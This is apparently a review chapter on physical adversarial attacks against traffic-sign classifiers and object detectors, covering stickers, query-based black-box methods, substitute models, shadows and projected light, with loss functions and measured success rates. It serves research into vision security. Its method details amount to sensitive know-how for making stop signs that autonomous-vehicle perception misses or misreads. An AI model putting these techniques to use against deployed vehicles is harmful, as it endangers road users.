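This is strong evidence against the objection about angle, because the optimization allowed any rotation of the object, but it is weaker evidence about distance. The simulated camera moved only between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, a factor of 1.2, while a car that approaches a sign from 60 metres to 6 covers a factor of ten. The zoom test on the cat covered a factor of five, but only digitally. The team also filmed printed versions of the cat with a phone from various distances and reported that they kept working, but gave no success rate. Inception v3 is a classifier, so the Illinois group could still say that nobody had fooled a detector.

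### Signs that fooled a classifier but not YOLO

In October, Lu's team published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from the RP2 experiment, including some that Evtimov's group supplied in full resolution. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu's team gave no detection rates because it considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

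They blamed the way the earlier experiment prepared its images. Cropping every photograph tightly to the sign and resizing it to a standard square makes distant and near signs look much alike, as it does frontal and slanted views. The classifier is then never tested on most of the variation that a moving car produces.

An object detector's crop can be noticeably off-center and still count as correct. Researchers score a predicted box by intersection over union, the area it shares with the true box divided by the area the two cover together, and often accept anything above 0.5. Suppose a sign is 100 pixels wide and high, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 18 pixels too far right and 18 too low. The shared area is 82 × 82 = 6,724 pixels and the combined area is 13,276, which gives a score of 0.506, just above the threshold. If the crop were resized to 32 by 32 pixels, the same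 error would shift the stickers by almost six pixels both horizontally and vertically.

LISA-CNN and YOLO also differed in resolution. LISA-CNN took 32 by 32 pixel images as input, and Lu's team suspected that an attacker needs to change fewer pixels in such a small image. Each prediction in the version of YOLO they described uses at least 64 by 64 pixels, as well as the sign's surroundings, which a tight crop removes.

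Lu's team also had a theoretical reason for suspicion. A network that is accurate on ordinary images makes few errors on them. For one pattern to fool it at every combination of two viewing angles and a scale, those rare errors would have to occur throughout a three-dimensional family of images. The team found it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed the variation. The turtle counts against this explanation, since cropping can't undo the rotation of a solid object, and an optimizer still found a pattern that caused errors across viewpoints.

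The experiment has a confound. Evtimov's group had computed their patterns on two small sign classifiers, and Lu's team tested them on detectors with different weights and training data. The patterns may have failed because detectors are harder to fool, or because the patterns were made for other models. To find out which, someone had to compute a pattern on a detector. The October paper did not rule out that such a pattern could work. It claimed only that no evidence yet existed of a physical sign that fools a detector.

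### A loss for many boxes

Any one of a detector's boxes can give the sign away, so Eykholt and colleagues replaced the loss in RP2 with the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the image:

J(x) = maximum over all cells s and boxes b of P("stop" in box b of cell s)

Suppose three boxes cover the sign with probabilities of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.05, and the detector reports anything above 0.25. The loss is the highest probability, 0.70. The optimizer lowers that probability until it drops below 0.40, then lowers whichever is highest, and the attack succeeds only when all three are under 0.25. The average would be a worse loss because probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05 average 0.23, which is under the threshold, yet the detector still reports the sign.

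Early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image. The team therefore placed and rotated the sign at random throughout the optimization, so that the pattern had to work against many different cells. They also dropped the norm that limited the size of the perturbation, because it produced speckled patterns that blurred away at a distance. Instead, they penalized total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, though the usual norms are the same for both. This penalty made the optimizer favour large patches, which a camera can resolve from further away.

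For a targeted attack it isn't enough to push one score down. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, wanted Faster R-CNN to label a stop sign as a person. Faster R-CNN proposes many overlapping regions and classifies each, so they averaged the loss over all m of them:

J(x) = (1/m) × sum over regions r of J(f(xᵣ), y*)

Here xᵣ is the part of the image inside region r. Chen and colleagues averaged this again over random backgrounds, positions, rotations and sizes. Faster R-CNN discards surplus regions between its two stages, and no gradient passes through that step. So at each iteration they ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and computed the gradient through the second stage only. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters.

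### What the detectors missed outdoors

In December 2017, the Illinois group of Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made three patterns of increasing strength that lowered Faster R-CNN's stop-sign scores over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a sign. All three worked in digital tests, where the detector found between 1 and 10 of 110 altered signs with the two weaker patterns. When the group printed the patterns and drove past them, the weaker two had little effect. The strongest still reduced detection, with Faster R-CNN finding the altered sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for a real sign nearby.

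The background explains much of that gap. In front of trees, the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the real one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the real one in 80 of 128. The team suspected that the pattern had too little contrast with the trees. Chen and colleagues later objected that even people would find the sign hard to see there. However, the altered sign was 30 inches wide and the real one 20, which made the altered sign easier to detect and so worked against the attack.

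At the end of the same month, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* that stickers kept YOLO from detecting a stop sign until the camera was about three to four feet away. The full paper followed in 2018. The table compares its outdoor results with those of the Illinois group and ShapeShifter.

| Pattern | Detector | Frames in which the detector did not report the altered sign as a stop sign | Same measure for a real sign |
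|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, strongest pattern | Faster R-CNN | 131 of 209 (62.7%) | 54 of 205 (26.3%) |
| RP2 poster | YOLO v2 | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | no figure |
| RP2 stickers | YOLO v2 | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | no figure |
| RP2 poster, transfer attack | Faster R-CNN | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | no figure |
| RP2 stickers, transfer attack | Faster R-CNN | 47 of 249 (18.9%) | no figure |
| ShapeShifter, "person" | Faster R-CNN | 404 of 405 (99.8%) | 0 of 405 |
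| ShapeShifter, "sports ball" | Faster R-CNN | 445 of 445 (100%) | 0 of 445 |
| ShapeShifter, untargeted | Faster R-CNN | 367 of 367 (100%) | 0 of 367 |

The RP2 figures are hard to interpret because the tables include no results for a clean sign, which would show how many frames the detector misses without an attack. Faster R-CNN also ran with its default threshold of 80%, so a stop sign with a score of 79% counted as hidden. The team started recording 30 feet from the sign, a distance that a car at 20 mph covers in about one second. Indoors, the poster and the stickers each hid the sign from YOLO in about 85% of frames, so moving outdoors lowered the success rate by 13 to 22 percentage points.

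ShapeShifter is the strongest evidence of the three. Chen and colleagues placed a real stop sign beside the altered one and drove toward both from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, at a threshold of only 30%. But the pattern hid the altered sign more reliably than it caused the intended misclassification. The sign designed to be detected as a person was detected as one in 190 frames and went undetected in 214.

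Their indoor photographs, taken from 15 positions like those in the sticker experiment, show the same gap. The "person" pattern produced the target label in 87% of them and some failure in 93%. The figures for "sports ball" were 40% and 93%. None of the three patterns worked at 5 feet and 60 degrees, an angle the team hadn't simulated.

### Patterns for far and near

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) aimed to fool object detectors at distances of up to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. They had white-box access to YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN and built a hiding attack and an appearing attack.

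For the hiding attack they put stickers on a real stop sign and added a term to the loss:

α · (box confidence) + β · (probability of "stop") + c / Σ|v − v′|²

Here v and v′ are the values that the clean and the altered sign produce in the network's hidden layers. The last term shrinks as the two sets of values move apart, so the optimizer disturbs the sign's features early in the network as well as the final score. The team also pasted the sign into street scenes from a web search, beside the road and at a plausible size, whereas earlier methods had used random backgrounds. The realistic scenes helped more, raising average success on YOLO v3 from 31% to 53% of frames, and the hidden-layer term raised it further to 60%.

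The appearing attack uses a poster, 60 centimetres square, designed to make the detector report a stop sign. The attack is difficult because the poster covers only a few pixels from far away but fills much of the frame from close up. YOLO v3 detects objects on three grids, and Zhao and colleagues always attacked the finest, which detects small objects and has the fewest pixels to work with. They nested one pattern inside another by letting the optimizer change the whole poster when it looks small, but only the centre when it looks large. From 5 metres, the central 15 centimetres cover about as many pixels as the whole poster does from 20, so the finest grid can detect a stop sign at both distances.

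The hiding attack worked better at long range, succeeding in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. A small part of the 89% is explained by YOLO v3 missing clean signs at the longest range, about 15% of them on average over the four angles. The appearing attack worked better at short range. It succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, and on a sunny day its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres.

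Zhao and colleagues also drove past the signs from a starting point 25 metres away, while a passenger filmed with a phone.

| Attack and speed | Straight road | Left turn at a crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

The figures are percentages of frames. Speed made little difference to the hiding attack, but the turn lowered its success rate by 11 or 12 percentage points. The paper's conclusion reports success above 72% at 30 km/h but omits the 60% at the crossroads.

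### Votes, context and conspicuous patterns

The objection about distance held up worst of the Illinois objections. It was right for patterns computed from a single view, but once attackers optimized over many views, hiding attacks tended to work better far away and fail close up. Lu and colleagues found this in their own December data. When the strongest pattern was in front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected it in none of 34 distant frames and in 8 of 18 near ones.

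That undermines the majority vote they had described, because the vote would now begin with frames in which the sign is missing. A vote can still help if it requires only a handful of confident detections, because a hidden sign produces no rival label. A car using that rule might still stop for the RP2 poster, which YOLO recognized in 59 of 215 outdoor frames, but with ShapeShifter's "person" sign it would have had one such frame in 405. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) tested attacks against object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, and found that tracking makes the attack harder but carefully made patterns still succeed.

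The objection about context was correct, but it did not settle whether the attack works. Zhao and colleagues varied the sign's surroundings and measured how often the stickers kept an object detector from finding the sign.

| Setting | YOLO v3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, no pole | 100% | 91.1% |
| Indoors, on a pole | 92.4% | 75.1% |
| Outdoors, no pole | 76.6% | 81% |
| Outdoors, on a pole | 53% | 67% |

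Attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector succeed less often when the sign is on a pole beside a road than when the same sign is in an office. The success rate is 47 percentage points lower for YOLO v3 and 24 points lower for Faster R-CNN. Laboratory rates for detectors therefore overstate what an attacker would achieve on a street, even without accounting for the car's other systems.

Shifting boxes also seem to have limited attackers, mainly by forcing them to use more conspicuous patterns. Lu and colleagues concluded that having to predict a box acts as a natural defence, since every pattern that worked for them was large and obvious. When they confined the pattern to a small part of the sign, it only occasionally fooled the detector. Later groups did succeed with stickers, but Zhao's covered 20 to 25% of the sign. When Zhao's team tinted their stickers red to blend in, outdoor success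 dropped to about 30%. ShapeShifter's targeted success indoors fell from 87% to 13% when its "person" pattern was made fainter. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field, still lists making attacks inconspicuous as a difficulty, because a camera only registers large changes and a traffic sign is so plain that large changes stand out.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions why anyone would use such an attack, since an attacker who doesn't mind being obvious can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The argument is strong against attacks that hide the sign from the detector using patterns nobody would mistake for graffiti. It is weaker against an altered sign that drivers still obey and nobody thinks to repair, but none of the detector experiments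 tested whether people would overlook these patterns.

The move to an unfamiliar model, which confounded the October test, greatly affects whether an attack works. The high success rates against detectors came from attackers who had the model's weights. When Chen and colleagues ran their 15 indoor photographs through seven other detectors, the detectors still found a stop sign in 60 of 105 cases with the "person" pattern and in 102 of 105 with the untargeted one. Zhao and colleagues had more success with stickers computed on Faster R-CNN, which hid the sign from other detectors in 58 to 78% of outdoor frames, but stickers computed on YOLO v3 mostly did so in less than 20%.

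## Attacks that see only scores or labels

The attackers in the sticker and detector experiments computed gradients from the model's weights. A gradient describes how the output changes when the input does, so an attacker who lacks the weights but can query the model can measure the gradient instead.

### Measuring a slope with queries

Take the toy classifier with logits of 6 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit 45". The attacker wants to close the gap of 3. They raise one pixel value by 0.01, submit the image and find a gap of 2.9996. Then they lower the same value by 0.01 from where it started and find a gap of 3.0004. The gap changed by −0.0008 over a distance of 0.02, so its slope is −0.04, and raising that pixel value helps the attacker. For any loss f and small step h, the estimate is

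slope for value i ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. This is a two-sided finite difference. Optimization that relies on such estimates is called zeroth-order, because it uses only values of the function and no derivatives.

Estimating the slope for each pixel value takes two queries, so one gradient for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, takes 6,144. A pattern for a real sign also has to work from many viewpoints, and averaging the gradient over 100 views takes 614,400 queries for a single optimization step. The attack may need hundreds of steps. A one-sided estimate, which compares each altered image with the original, needs about half as many queries but is less accurate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives a figure of 120,001 queries for a one-sided estimate on an image with 120,000 values.

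Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made the approach practical by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so each full estimate would have taken 536,406 queries. Their software repeatedly picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes and updates the values. It starts with a coarse pattern enlarged to fit the image, and later concentrates on the regions that have changed most. The estimates are rough, but the fast gradient sign method had already shown that an attacker can succeed with only the sign of each slope. Hsiao (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous*, later used zeroth-order optimization to attack sign classifiers with lamps.

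Attacks that use stickers need even fewer queries. If the sticker's mask covers a tenth of the image, there are about 307 values to test, which takes about 614 queries per gradient. If every block of 4 by 4 pixels must be a single shade of grey, the whole image has 64 values, and a gradient takes 128 queries.

Random directions save even more. The attacker changes all the pixel values at once, each up or down at random, and measures the slope along that combined direction with two queries. Averaging over s random directions ξₖ gives

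gradient ≈ (1/s) · sum over k of [ ( f(x + α·ξₖ) − f(x − α·ξₖ) ) / 2α ] · ξₖ

where α is the size of the step. An estimate from one direction is mostly noise, but the noise shrinks in the average and the true slope remains. Fifty directions cost 100 queries whatever the size of the image, though the estimate is noisier for a large one. Ilyas and colleagues used this idea and put the saving over earlier gradient-estimation attacks at two to three orders of magnitude. According to *SoK* (2023), an overview of black-box attacks, most later work on gradient estimation looked for better random directions. The attacker can also draw a new simulated view at every step, so that the average over views builds up during the run instead of multiplying the cost of each step by 100.

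### What raw logits are worth

All of this depends on seeing very small changes in the output. Suppose the logits are 20 for "stop", 3 for "speed limit 45" and 1 for "yield". The probability of "speed limit 45" is then about 0.00000004. If a change to the image raises the "speed limit 45" logit from 3 to 4, an attacker who sees logits can tell that the gap to "stop" has shrunk from 17 to 16. The probability nearly triples, to 0.00000011, but an interface that prints three decimals shows 0.000 until the gap has fallen to about 7.6. An attacker who sees only that output has no guidance for more than half of the work of closing the gap.

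The problem comes from the rounding, since a complete and unrounded list of probabilities contains every difference between the logits. Taking logarithms recovers them, because the softmax denominator is the same for all classes and cancels:

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

In the example, ln 0.0000000414 − ln 1 is about −17. The attacker still doesn't learn the logits themselves, but only the gaps matter. As *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) explains, the unknown constant cancels in a finite-difference attack. For a target label t, ZOO therefore minimizes

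(largest ln pᵢ among the other classes) − ln pₜ

which falls to zero when the target draws level with its strongest rival. Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class almost all of the probability.

Raw logits therefore help an attacker most when the classifier is very confident and the alternative is a rounded or shortened list of probabilities. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives the example of defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on probabilities from an earlier one. Attacks on such networks tend to succeed significantly more often when they use the logits than when they use the softmax output. Noise can also easily hide small differences in the scores, and *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes randomizing the output as a defence.

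### Making a score out of labels

If the model returns only a label, a tiny change to the image almost never changes that label, so nearly every finite difference is zero. Ilyas's group instead added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the model returned the target label. If the model labels 5 of 25 noisy copies "speed limit 60", the score is 0.2, and a better pattern might raise it to 0.24. The method needs a starting image that already gets the target label some of the time, or noise strong enough to produce it by chance.

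In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Woitschek and Schneider (2023) compared attacks with different kinds of access to one sign classifier, a spatial-transformer network that labels over 99.9% of the German test set correctly. They tried to make it classify a stop sign as "speed limit 60". They used RP2's objective with estimated gradients and tested each pattern in 1,000 simulated views. For the restricted patterns in the table, they added a penalty for rough texture and unprintable colours.

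| Access | Queries per gradient estimate | Target label, unrestricted pattern | Target label, restricted pattern | Still "stop", restricted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | none | 98.2% | 76.4% | 18.1% |
| All probabilities | 4,000 | 92.7% | 65.6% | 31.7% |
| Label only | 200,000 | 90.6% | 61.2% | 37.5% |
| None (black rectangles placed by hand) | none | no figure | 46.9% | 18.9% |

With probabilities, the engineers used 2,000 random directions and two queries for each, making 4,000 measurements. With only labels, each measurement took 50 queries, one for each noisy copy. Seeing only labels therefore required 50 times as many queries, and it lowered the attack's success rate by 2 percentage points with an unrestricted pattern and about 4 with a restricted one. With probabilities and only 100 directions, the unrestricted pattern still produced the target label in 46.8% of views.

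For the last row, Woitschek and Schneider put black rectangles where the computed patterns were concentrated, so this attack still required computing those patterns first. The classifier recognized the stop sign about as rarely as it did with the white-box pattern. Exact gradients mainly gave the attacker control over which wrong label the classifier produced. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, notes that Woitschek and Schneider ran no real-world tests.

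### GRAPHITE

Eykholt's group left open the question of how to use RP2 in a black-box setting. Two of its members, Earlence Fernandes and Atul Prakash, later worked on an answer with Feng, Mangaokar and others (2020). Their paper, *GRAPHITE*, presents a method that needs only labels, chooses the sticker area automatically, and produces stickers that worked on a real stop sign. The target was GTSRB-CNN, one of the two networks from the sticker experiment, trained to 97.7% accuracy.

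GRAPHITE also makes a score out of labels, but it uses simulated views where Ilyas's group used noise. The score is the share of 100 views in which the classifier gives the target label. The views vary in angle by up to 50 degrees either way, and also in brightness, blur and cropping. Feng and colleagues call this share transform-robustness. It estimates how well a sticker would work on a street, and because it can move in steps of one percentage point, it also gives the optimizer something gradual to follow. The software tries to solve

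minimize over M and δ:  λ · (number of pixels in M) − (share of views with the target label)

where M is again the mask, δ the perturbation, and λ the weight given to a small sticker. Feng and colleagues prove that finding the best mask of limited size is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore use an approximation:

1. Lay a picture of the target sign over the whole of the victim sign.
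2. Cut one block of 4 by 4 pixels out of this overlay and measure how far the share falls. Put the block back, repeat for every other block, and sort them by importance.
3. Use a binary search to find how many of the least important blocks can go at once while the share stays at 85% or more.
4. Go through the remaining blocks one at a time. Remove a block if that improves the objective and the share stays at 65% or more.
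5. Fix the shape that remains and adjust its colours along random directions to raise the share, using up to 20,000 queries.

The attack starts with the complete target sign, such as a speed-limit sign, and cuts pieces away, which gives useful scores from the beginning. Starting with a stop sign and adding pieces would give a score of zero nearly every time, because the classifier still labels it a stop sign in almost every view when only one small piece has been added.

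The team arrived at this procedure after simpler ones failed. They first tried the method from *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), which measures how far an image has to move in a given direction before its label changes. It took about 920,000 queries, and the resulting patterns worked in 1.5% of views. Adding the simulated views raised that share to 80%, but took almost two million queries, and the pattern covered 59% of the image. Directly optimizing the share of views in which the pattern worked took only 5,500 queries and reached 98%, but the pattern covered 97% of the image, which is little better than pasting one sign over another.

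The full procedure found patterns for all 1,806 combinations of victim and target among the 43 German sign types. On average, the patterns worked in 77.8% of views, covered 16.6% of the image and took 126,000 queries to find. Many of those queries come from the second step, which uses 100 for every block. Removing blocks in random order instead roughly halved the total to 62,100 queries, and the patterns still worked in 76.4% of views.

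The paper's abstract also gives a much lower figure, an average of 566 queries for 92.2% of the pairs. It comes from a setting with one simulated view and a random order of blocks, where a pair counted as a success if its pattern worked in any of the test views. Averaged over all pairs, the patterns worked in 19.9% of the views. That may be enough for a digital file, but a pattern fit for a street took more than 200 times as many queries.

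Feng and colleagues tested two of the robust patterns as stickers on a 30-inch stop sign. The stickers covered only about 9% and 10% of the image, and each pattern took around 131,000 queries. The team took five photographs from each of 14 positions, up to 40 feet away, in three kinds of light. They also filmed while driving toward the sign in a private car park and analysed every tenth frame. The reported success rates are for targeted attacks.

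| Target label | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% of 40 |
| Pedestrians | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% of 39 |

RP2's art stickers, computed with full access to the weights, had reached an 80% success rate in the laboratory against the same network design. GRAPHITE's result shows that an attacker doesn't need the weights if they can query the classifier enough times. It doesn't show that GRAPHITE is the better attack, because the target labels and trained weights differ between the two tests.

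The crops came mostly from YOLO v3, which is closer to what a car would do than cropping by hand. But YOLO v3 had to find the altered stop sign before the classifier could misclassify it, and the team hand-cropped the distant frames in which it failed. A car that used the detector's own label might not have been fooled. The stop sign is also a convenient target because it is large and has room for most other signs. A triangular yield sign has no room for the corners of an octagon, and GRAPHITE's attempt to turn "yield" into "stop" worked in 0% of views.

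Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tried to reproduce GRAPHITE at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They used the white-box version, which should be easier. With the original simulated views, the average share was 75.4%, close to the published 77.5%. It fell to 55.0% with a different set of views, which suggests that the patterns are partly fitted to the views used to make them. It fell to 23% when they simulated a change of perspective.

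They then printed patches on A4 paper and stuck them on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. The attack still worked when the lighting changed, but small changes in camera angle could make it fail. Despite their expertise in AI and security, they didn't manage to set up a stable process for making working patches in the limited time they had. Their physical tests were only qualitative, and they didn't test the label-only version, so their results don't refute Feng's field results. But newcomers using the same code may have considerably less success than a method's inventors report.

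### Copying the model

An attacker can also use the target's labels to train a substitute model, then attack the substitute with ordinary gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) did this to a classifier of German signs in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They first had the target label 500 or 1,000 pictures of signs and trained a substitute on the answers. Then they altered the pictures to probe where the substitute's labels changed, had the target label the new ones, and trained again. Two of the substitutes were only about 71% accurate, but the attacks still transferred to the target. The researchers found no strong link between a substitute's accuracy and how well its attacks transferred.

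Woitschek and Schneider also attacked a sign classifier through copies of it, using unrestricted patterns in simulated views. One copy had the same design as the original and was started from ten pictures per class. Its patterns produced the attacker's chosen label in 95.8% of views. Another copy had a different design and was started from general photographs without traffic signs. It labelled 95.2% of German signs correctly, and its patterns succeeded in 94.8% of views. With SqueezeNet, a smaller network, the rate was 77.3%. An attacker can therefore copy a sign classifier from labels alone, without knowing its design or having any pictures of signs.

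Eykholt and colleagues justified white-box access with the claim that an attacker could get a close approximation of a car's model by reverse engineering the vehicle with "model extraction attacks". They didn't carry out such an extraction, and neither Woitschek and Schneider nor Feng's team reports extracting a model from a car. The copying experiments support the claim only for a classifier that accepts digital images and can be queried thousands of times.

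The other route is to read the weights out of the car's computer. Feng and colleagues expect that to be hard, because manufacturers use proprietary formats and strip out information that would help someone reconstruct the software. Wang and colleagues know of no effective general method. Extraction could still be possible, and an attacker would need to succeed with only one car of a popular model. But the sticker paper only assumes that an attacker can obtain the classifier, and RP2's success rates apply to a car only if someone has obtained the one it uses.

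### An edge patch computed on a substitute

An attacker who can neither extract the model nor query it must rely on a transfer attack. Targeted transfer attacks are especially unreliable, as Ilyas's group noted, because two networks that both misclassify a sign may give it different labels.

*The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, gives recent figures for this situation. Its attack, TSEP, puts a narrow printed ring along the edge of a sign and leaves the number or symbol in the middle uncovered, since that is where drivers look. Segment Anything, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, traces the sign. A second network then fills a ring whose width is 4% of the image's shorter side. Its training loss has three parts:

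- the logit of the correct class, averaged over four random changes of angle, size, brightness and contrast
- a penalty for colours that differ from the sign around them
- a penalty for texture that differs from the sign, which takes effect once the colours are close

The attack is untargeted. The abstract mentions limited query budgets, but the method computes gradients through the classifier, so the attacker needs at least the substitute model's weights. In digital tests on 265 pictures, the best success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%.

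For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 15 degrees. The patterns came from GTSRB-CNN. All four classifiers labelled every clean print correctly.

| Classifier | Access | Photographs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | Weights | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | None (transfer) | 51.7% |
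| ResNet18 | None (transfer) | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | None (transfer) | 43.3% |

Losing access to the target classifier lowered the attacker's success rate by 27 to 35 percentage points. The transfer rates are probably overestimates, because the researchers printed the patterns that had transferred best in digital tests. All four classifiers were also trained on the same dataset, whereas a manufacturer would use its own.

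The test distances were also short. A 21-centimetre print at 1.5 metres looks as large as a full-size stop sign at about 5.4 metres, and the success rate was already falling as the camera moved back. A ring that takes up 4% of the picture's width covers about one pixel when the sign is 25 pixels wide. Leaving the symbol visible is sensible, but these tests don't show that such a thin pattern would work at the distances where a car needs to read a sign.

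### What a car shows to someone who queries it

Woitschek and Schneider write that deployed sign-recognition systems give the user only the top class. A car with a sign display shows this as an icon on the dashboard, without logits or probabilities, so an attacker who has only the finished car cannot use finite differences on scores. Commercial image services return more information. Google's Cloud Vision returned scores for up to ten labels per picture when Ilyas's group fooled it with a targeted attack. Clarifai, another such service, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that minimum price, GRAPHITE's 126,000 queries would cost about $300.

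A car is much slower to query. The attacker has to put a sign, or a screen showing one, in front of the camera and wait for an icon that may appear late. If each query took ten seconds, GRAPHITE's 566-query setting would take about an hour and a half, and its robust setting would take almost 15 days of continuous querying. One of Woitschek and Schneider's label-only gradient estimates would take 23 days.

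The camera also limits how small a change the attacker can test. ZOO changed pixel values by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fortieth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and no camera would register that on a printed sign. GRAPHITE's blocks are coarse enough to show up in a photograph. Its search could in principle run on a real car, but Feng and colleagues ran it on their own classifier and used the physical sign only to test the finished stickers. It is probably more practical for an attacker to compute several patterns on a substitute model, then use a few queries on the car to see which one works.

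## Attacks that use light instead of stickers

A sticker on a stop sign affects every car that passes. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, compare this to removing or covering the sign, and expect passengers to become suspicious when their cars fail to stop. They used a projector to shine a pattern onto the sign instead. An attacker can switch the pattern on for a particular car and off once it has passed, which leaves no trace on the sign. The attacker only needs a clear line of sight to the sign and doesn't have to touch it.

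Other groups have tried shadows, mirrors, flashlights and infrared light. These attacks aren't limited by what a printer can reproduce, but daylight can interfere with them.

### What light can do to a sign

Projectors and shadows give an attacker fewer colours to work with than a printer does. A printed sticker can turn a red surface black or white. A projector can only add light, and red paint absorbs most of the blue and green, so most projections on the red part of a stop sign still look reddish. A shadow can only reduce the light that reaches the sign.

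A projected pattern also gets weaker as the ambient light, the light already falling on the sign, gets stronger. Both are measured in lux. If the ambient light is A and the projector adds P, the lit parts of the sign receive more light than the unlit parts by a factor of

(A + P) / A

Lovisotto's projector put about 800 lux of white light on the sign. In ambient light of 120 lux, that brightens the surface by a factor of 920/120, or about 7.7. The factor falls to 2.3 at 600 lux and to 1.04 at 18,000 lux, the team's figure for a sunny day, so the pattern almost disappears in the sun. A shorter camera exposure doesn't help, because it darkens the pattern and the rest of the sign by the same factor. To reach 7.7 in that sunlight, the projector would have to deliver 120,000 lux.

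A shadow attack works best on a sunny day, because a piece of cardboard blocks direct sunlight however bright it is. Attacks that use mirrors also work better in brighter sun.

### Cardboard shadows

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, simulated a shadow by darkening a triangle on a photograph of a sign. They used a colour system with one channel for lightness and two for colour, multiplied the lightness inside the triangle by a factor k, and left the colour channels alone. In photographs of real shadows, k averaged 0.43. The attacker has only six numbers to choose, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners:

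minimize over the corners:  average over t of P(correct label | t(shadowed image))

Here t is again a random change of view, blur or brightness, and the team also varied k. The attacker needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights. Zeroth-order gradient estimates were unreliable because the corners move in whole pixels, so the team used particle swarm optimization instead. In this method, many candidate triangles move at once, each drawn toward the best position it has found and the best position any of them has found.

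In digital tests on single images, the shadows fooled LISA-CNN 98.2% of the time after an average of 91 queries, and GTSRB-CNN 90.5% of the time after an average of 127. A fainter shadow (k = 0.7) lowered these rates to 73% and 67%. The team had removed images that were already dark.

In an outdoor test, researchers used cardboard to cast a shadow on an American 25 mph sign and filmed it while moving closer. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames, and in 95.9% of them it gave the same wrong label, "speed limit 35". A majority vote over the frames would therefore have given the wrong answer. The attack is formally untargeted, but once the search had found a wrong label, the researchers ran it again to make that label as stable as possible.

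They also tested four speed-limit signs in a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun, and the classifier misread each in at least 95% of frames. For three of the four signs, it confused similar speeds, such as 30 and 35 mph. The team reports no physical test on a stop sign, so the video results provide little evidence about the most dangerous kind of error.

The sun's movement limits how long a shadow attack lasts. If the cardboard is a metre in front of the sign, its shadow moves at least 4 millimetres a minute. Zhong and colleagues suggest using this movement to schedule an attack for rush hour. In their simulation, a German 30 km/h sign was classified as "speed limit 80" for two minutes, then as "speed limit 20" for 45 seconds, and then correctly again. They never tried a scheduled attack on a real sign.

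### A projector in a lecture theatre

Lovisotto's team had white-box access. To find out which colours they could produce, they projected 27 colours onto a stop sign, filmed the results, and trained a small neural network C to predict the colour a camera would record. Gradients can pass through this network, so the software can work back from the detector's output to the image in the projector:

minimize over w:  average over t of J(f(t(C(x, w)))) + λ‖C(x, w) − x‖ₚ + TV(w)

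Here w is the projected image, x is the clean sign, and TV is the total-variation penalty that Eykholt's group had used against detectors. The loss J is the probability of "stop", summed over all boxes if the target is a detector. The projected image is a grid of 25 by 25 single-colour cells, so that a camera can make it out from further away.

The team put a mid-range office projector 2 metres from a real stop sign in a lecture theatre. They filmed the sign with a phone from up to 12 metres away and 30 degrees to either side, and used a floodlight to raise the ambient light. The table shows the share of frames in which each model failed to detect a stop sign.

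| Ambient light | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
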